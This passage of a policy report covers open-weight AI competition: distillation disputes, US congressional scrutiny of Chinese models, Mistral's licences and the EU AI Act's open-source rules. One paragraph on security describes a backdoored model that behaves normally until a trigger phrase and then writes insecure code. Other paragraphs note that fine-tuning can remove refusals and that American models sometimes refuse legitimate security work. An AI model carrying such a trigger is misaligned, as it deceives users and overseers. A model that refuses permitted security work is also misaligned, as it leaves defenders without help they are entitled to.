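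Later evidence suggests that distillation matters more than Lambert allowed. Sources told The Business Times that countermeasures by OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed Chinese development and were part of the reason Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release. OpenAI and Anthropic have described these defences only in general terms, such as detecting suspicious patterns of use and blocking accounts.

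But if the sources are right, losing distillation delayed Z.ai by only a month or two, and losing chips could delay it longer. Z.ai still hoped to release GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, until the new limits on overseas computing threatened to push it into 2027. Z.ai also released GLM-5.4 on 23 November and claims that a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size, which would have been hard for a company that depended wholly on copying.

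Distillation seems to help Chinese developers catch up faster and more cheaply, which gives American companies a real grievance. But Chinese developers could probably build strong models without it, so stopping distillation would probably leave them further behind without ending open-weight competition.

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. The bill would require the government to assess distillation campaigns and publish a list of those responsible, and would allow sanctions against them. Some technology investors find the outrage over distillation excessive. Shao and Graylin report that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", and the investor David Friedberg have compared distillation with Google's early use of Yahoo's search results. American AI companies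 themselves face lawsuits from writers and artists whose work they used without permission.

### Security and protectionism

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published the most detailed case against Chinese open-weight models on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation of companies including Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. They compare the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be harder to remove, because people can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

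The comparison is strongest on dependence. A business that has built its systems around Qwen may need months to switch, and Alibaba can keep its next model closed or charge for it, as it did with Qwen4-Max. But nobody can take back the version the business already has, and the business does not need Alibaba to maintain it. The business can also run the model on American computers without sending data to China. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs Qwen this way, using only American hosting providers.

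Running a model at home does not remove every risk, as John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee, stresses. A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, then write insecure code. War on the Rocks warns that security teams would find such a trigger extremely difficult to detect if they did not know what to look for. The same article argues that open models are unsafe by citing 352,000 suspicious files that researchers found in about 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Malicious files are a different problem because anyone can upload one, so the figure is little evidence of what Chinese laboratories teach their models.

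Federal testers have found evidence that Chinese models have weak safeguards. Daniel Remler's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (CNAS, 2026) summarises five reports on these models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking or online fraud, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The testers also found that Chinese models often followed the Communist Party's positions.

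Criminals anywhere can do harm with a model that helps them, and stopping Airbnb from using Qwen for customer service would not keep them from using it. The House committees cite attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a DeepSeek model, but an American ban on business use would not have prevented those attacks. Lambert argues that such a ban could even weaken defenders, because American closed models sometimes refuse security work, as Hugging Face found in July. The case for restricting business use therefore rests mainly on the risks of hidden triggers and dependence on Chinese models, rather than on criminal misuse.

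Critics suspect a commercial motive. Sacks wrote in July that the leading closed laboratories, "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue", wanted the government to eliminate open competition. Shao and Graylin suggest that rivalry may be the only real reason for a ban, which would leave American businesses paying more than their foreign competitors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House, worries that researchers would lose models they need to study.

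The laboratories stand to gain from a ban, and their lobbying is good evidence that they know it, but the security concerns could still be valid. Huang's reassurance about backdoors deserves as much suspicion as the laboratories' warnings, because Nvidia sells more chips when people run open models.

The committees also accuse Beijing of supporting loss-making developers with state money so that they can charge prices too low for American companies to match. If so, American developers may be losing to subsidies rather than to better products. But Meta and Amazon can also pay for open models with profits from other businesses, so low prices alone are weak evidence of unfair competition.

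One way to tell a security rule from a protectionist one is to ask whether it would also apply to an American model with the same weakness. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, and keeping those that fail off the American market. Such a rule would be hard to call protectionist. Remler also wants testing, but would combine it with action to weaken China's developers, which goes beyond protecting American users.

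The committees and their critics agree that one remedy is better American open models. In their report, the committees found no American alternative that was competitive on both price and performance. Eleven days later, Amazon published Ergo, which comes close to Kimi K3.1 Pro in Amazon's own tests. Companies now have less reason to choose a Chinese model and would lose less if Chinese models were banned.

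### How the bills before Congress would affect open weights

As of August, the administration's safety review of new models did not cover open-weight ones, according to the Japanese technology site Cloud Watch (2026). Congress may change that. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

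For open weights, the power to block a model would be useful mainly before publication, since a regulator cannot recall downloaded copies.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the strictest on this point because it would require approval before release. If the regulator tested models with their safeguards removed, an American open developer would have to show that its model was still safe. Moonshot could still release Kimi from Beijing without approval. The regulator might be able to stop American companies from hosting it, but people could download it from servers abroad. Without restrictions on foreign models, the law could delay American open releases more than Chinese ones.

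The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Developers of open-weight models cannot monitor or correct downloaded copies, so the Act's effect on them would depend largely on whether they remained liable for copies that other people had altered. If they did, Meta might be able to bear the risk, but a start-up might keep its weights private.

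Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three. It grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue (FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). A revenue threshold favours open developers because giving a model away brings in less money than selling access. It would exempt most universities and small companies, but could also exclude a start-up that published a very capable model before earning much from it.

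In September senators were also negotiating a bill that would legally require AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm (a duty of care) and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three later proposals would override stronger state laws. Under those proposals, an open developer could still face different requirements in different states, even though it cannot publish weights in only one state. None of these proposals had become law by 4 December, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

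## Europe: Mistral and the AI Act's rules for open models

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, the kind of law that the US Congress was still debating in December 2026. The Act exempts some open models, but not the most powerful ones, from part of the paperwork it requires for closed models. Mistral, Europe's one leading laboratory, argued for lighter rules while legislators were negotiating the Act, and has since changed its own release policy several times.

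### What Mistral has published

Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023. They published their first models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but soon put limits on the larger ones.

| Model | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, Mixtral | 2023 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | Hosted access only |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | Free weights for research, paid licence for business |
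| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | Closed |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | Free weights, except for companies that sell access to models |

Mistral's licensing did not depend only on model size. Its *Model weights* page lists Ministral 8B, a small model, under the research licence, and Codestral, a programming model, under a licence that prohibits production use. Still, by mid-2025 Mistral's policy looked much like Google's: its small models were mostly open and its flagship was closed.

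Mistral broke that pattern with Large 3, publishing all 675 billion weights without commercial limits, although the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* found no information about the training data. DeepSeek and Moonshot had already published strong models, so Mistral had little or no lead to protect. Habibi's theory would predict that a company in that position releases its model.

Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion weights, of which 49 billion are active at any moment. Its licence is a compromise between open and closed release. Most companies can use, modify and share the weights for free, including in products they sell (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). But a company that sells access to models, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence for any commercial use. This rule applies to hosts of any size, whereas Moonshot's similar rule for Kimi K3 starts at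 $20 million in revenue.

Mistral offered Large 4 as a hosted preview on 6 October and published the weights on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reports that extra training in those three weeks raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41%, one point above GLM-5.3. Large 4 led open-weight models on that benchmark for six days, until Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Large 4 scored 26, against 32 for GLM-5.3 and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

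### Who pays for Mistral and what it sells

In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, nearly double its previous one, according to Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Samsung led the round, and *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund was a co-leader. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* also lists the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the chip-equipment maker ASML, Nvidia and several American venture capital firms among the investors.

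Mistral sells hosted models, coding tools, custom training and computing power in its own data centres. It says it has more than 125 large businesses as customers but did not give its revenue when it announced its funding round, so outsiders cannot tell which product earns the most. The Large 4 licence suggests that hosting is important to its revenue, because a company that earned mainly from custom training and data centres would have little reason to stop others from hosting its model.

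Mistral also uses openness as a selling point. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, describes the company's pitch to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI. A bank that holds the weights can keep using them if Mistral raises its prices, closes down or gets into a dispute with a government. Mistral makes the same argument for security teams, who could lose access to a hosted model during an attack. Such customers may pay more because the weights are available, which gives Mistral a reason to publish them. OpenAI has had less of this incentive because its customers are mostly content to use hosted models.

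### What one leading laboratory shows

Measured by its number of laboratories, Europe's field is about as concentrated as possible, yet its leading laboratory, Mistral, has published more than OpenAI or Anthropic. This is presumably why Fletcher and Khan call Mistral a partial counterexample to their account.

But Mistral also competes outside Europe. Its customers can choose GPT, Claude, Qwen or Kimi, so it is a small competitor in a crowded world market. On that view, its openness fits the claim. Whether Mistral supports the claim therefore depends on where one draws the boundary of an "ecosystem", so the claim needs a tighter definition of that term.

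Mistral's funders fit the claim better. They include manufacturers, governments, banks and venture funds from three continents, and none has the position Microsoft once had at OpenAI. Yet Mistral already had many investors when it kept Medium 3 closed, so having varied funders was not enough to produce an open flagship. The simplest explanation for its recent releases is that it trails the best open models and loses little by publishing.

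With only one laboratory, Europe also depends on that laboratory's decisions. Between early 2024 and late 2025, when Mistral restricted its largest models, no other European company published a comparable one. Public projects such as Apertus released open models, but these were much weaker.

### Mistral and the making of the AI Act

In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in the draft Act. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the models inside them. France's former digital minister, Cédric O, was advising the company. Negotiators agreed in December to keep the rules but exempt open-source models from some of them.

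Less than three months later, Mistral launched Mistral Large without publishing its weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained, because they had often been told that they needed to protect an independent European champion of open source. The exemption may still be good policy, but legislators who write a rule around one company's current strategy cannot count on that strategy staying the same.

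### Which duties an open model escapes

The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out the basic duties for developers of general-purpose models. Further duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks that come with the most advanced capabilities.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open-source model | The same, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
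| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
| A policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notifying the Commission, and assessing and reducing systemic risks | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Under the Act, developers of every open model still have two duties, which concern data and copyright. The Commission explains that these duties remain because a developer can publish weights under a free licence without revealing much about its training data, as Mistral did with Large 3.

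The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who qualifies for the exemption. The guidelines do not bind courts or companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025).

A developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, alter and redistribute the model for free. The European Commission (2025) gives four examples of terms that forfeit the exemption:

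- The licence allows only research or non-commercial use.
- It forbids users to pass the model on.
- Users need another licence once they have more than a certain number of customers.
- Some uses require a separate commercial licence.

Several well-known open-weight models seem to fail this test. Meta's limit of 700 million monthly users for Llama 2 almost exactly matches the third example, and the terms for hosting Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 and Mistral Large 4 look like the fourth. Large 3, gpt-oss and other models under Apache 2.0 pass. A licence that bans certain harmful uses, like BLOOM's, can also pass if the ban is proportionate to a serious risk, even though the licence doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source.

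In other ways the Act is much less strict than the Initiative, because it does not require developers to release the training code or a detailed account of the data. "Open source" in European law is therefore closer to "open-weight with a permissive licence".

A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model indirectly, for example by making users buy support before they can use it, or by offering it only on the developer's own website and showing them advertisements. But the developer can sell optional services, such as hosting or a premium version with extra tools, as long as the model itself stays free. Mistral could therefore earn money from hosting Large 3 without losing the exemption.

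### When someone who alters a model takes on duties

Anyone can train an open-weight model further, and the European Commission does not want everyone who does so to count as a developer. Someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

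Very few alterations come close. A third of the computing for Kimi K2.5, by Epoch AI's estimate, is about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, more than OLMo 3's whole main training run. If the original figure is unknown, the limit is a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Suppose a company trains Mistral Large 4 on another billion tokens. By the usual formula that takes

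6 × 49 billion × 1 billion ≈ 2.9 × 10^20 operations

which is about a hundredth of the lower limit and less than a ten-thousandth of the higher one.

Even a company that passes the threshold has to document only its own changes and data. But if the original model had systemic risk, the altered model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and manage those risks itself.

The rough test works well for ordinary business use but badly for safety, because someone can train away a model's refusals with very little computing, and the result may be much more dangerous than the original. The Commission calls its criterion "indicative", so it could still argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk. Even then, a person who wants to use the model for crime is unlikely to submit the documentation.

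### The threshold of 10^25 operations

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates of the computing used to train several models with its capability scores for them.

| Model | Weights | Training operations | Share of the threshold | Capability score |
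|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 210% | 126.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | Closed | 3.3 × 10^25 | 330% | 142.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Open | 4.9 × 10^24 | 49% | 140.8 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 660% | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Open | 4.2 × 10^24 | 42% | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 58% | 148.2 |

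All three open-weight models are below the threshold and the three closed ones are above it. This is partly because of which models were chosen, since Meta's open Llama 3.1 was trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in 2024, which is also above the threshold.

Kimi K3 has probably crossed the line. K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with more post-training, has 104 billion active weights. To reach the threshold, a model of that size needs

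10^25 ÷ (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 16 trillion tokens

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used roughly twice as many for Qwen 3. K3 would have stayed below 10^25 floating-point operations only if Moonshot used no more tokens than Meta did two years earlier. With 30 trillion tokens, its training compute would be about 1.9 × 10^25 operations.

It is harder to tell whether Mistral Large 4 crosses the threshold. It has fewer active weights, so it would need about 34 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 operations. But Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. If each did about 10^15 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its rated speed in a common number format, the cluster would reach 10^25 in a month. Training runs for flagship models often last longer than that. The licence probably disqualifies Large 4 from the exemption anyway, so the threshold matters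 mainly for the extra duties on systemic risk.

### Whether computing power still measures capability

Among models released at about the same time, those that used more compute are usually better. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5 in the same week, and GPT-5, which used about 13 times as much compute, scored nine points higher.

Over several years, the computing used to train a model stops being a reliable guide to its capability, because developers learn to build better models with less computing. GPT-4 took more than three times as much computing as Kimi K2.5 but scores 22 points lower. Kimi K2.5 also came within two points of GPT-5 with about a tenth of the computing, although Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's computing speculative and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. A fixed threshold therefore covers old models that no longer pose unusual risks and misses some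 new ones that might.

The Act has ways to correct both mistakes. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence and meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk, not as proof that there is none. The Commission can also declare on its own initiative that a model below the threshold has systemic risk, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

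These corrections make the rules fairer but less predictable. A small company about to publish an efficient model can calculate in advance how many operations its training will use, but it cannot know whether the Commission will judge the model as capable as the leading models. If the Commission does so after release, the company takes on duties for weights it no longer controls.

### What the Commission can do since August 2026

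The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory be fined 30% of it. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1.

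These powers work best on closed models. If the Commission finds a serious fault in Claude, Anthropic can change the hosted service for every customer at once or stop offering it in Europe.

The Commission could order Moonshot to withdraw Kimi K3 from the European market. Moonshot could then take down its own downloads and stop serving European customers. But companies that already had the weights could keep running them, and people could still find copies elsewhere. A fine might also be hard to collect from a company with few assets in Europe. The practical pressure on Moonshot would come from its wish to keep selling to Europeans, and a developer that earns little there would feel less of that pressure.

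Mistral reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests in the company's own tests. The company also noticed during the preview that the model might make attacks easier, and it plans to strengthen the safeguards over the coming months. As Cornelißen points out, people who run the weights themselves will get those improvements only if they install a new version. A European regulator with full authority over a cooperative European company would face the same limit.

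A foreign developer can avoid the Act's duties by clearly excluding the EU from its licence. If a European company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to document a training run it had no part in, which should discourage most businesses from doing this.

The exemption may also make it harder for the Commission to contact some foreign developers about their copyright duties. Those duties still apply to a Chinese start-up that publishes a model below the threshold under a permissive licence, but the start-up doesn't need a representative in Europe. Moonshot's licence for K3 seems not to qualify for the exemption, so the company should have a representative there.

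The Commission both enforces the AI Act and backs a fund that owns part of Mistral. The investment firm EQT manages the fund, which partly separates the two roles, but Mistral's foreign rivals may still wonder whether the Commission would fine a company it has helped fund.

By early December 2026, the Commission had had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models for only four months, too short a time to show how it will use that power on open-weight models. In November 2025 it proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. The amendments did not change the open-source exemption or the training-compute threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations.
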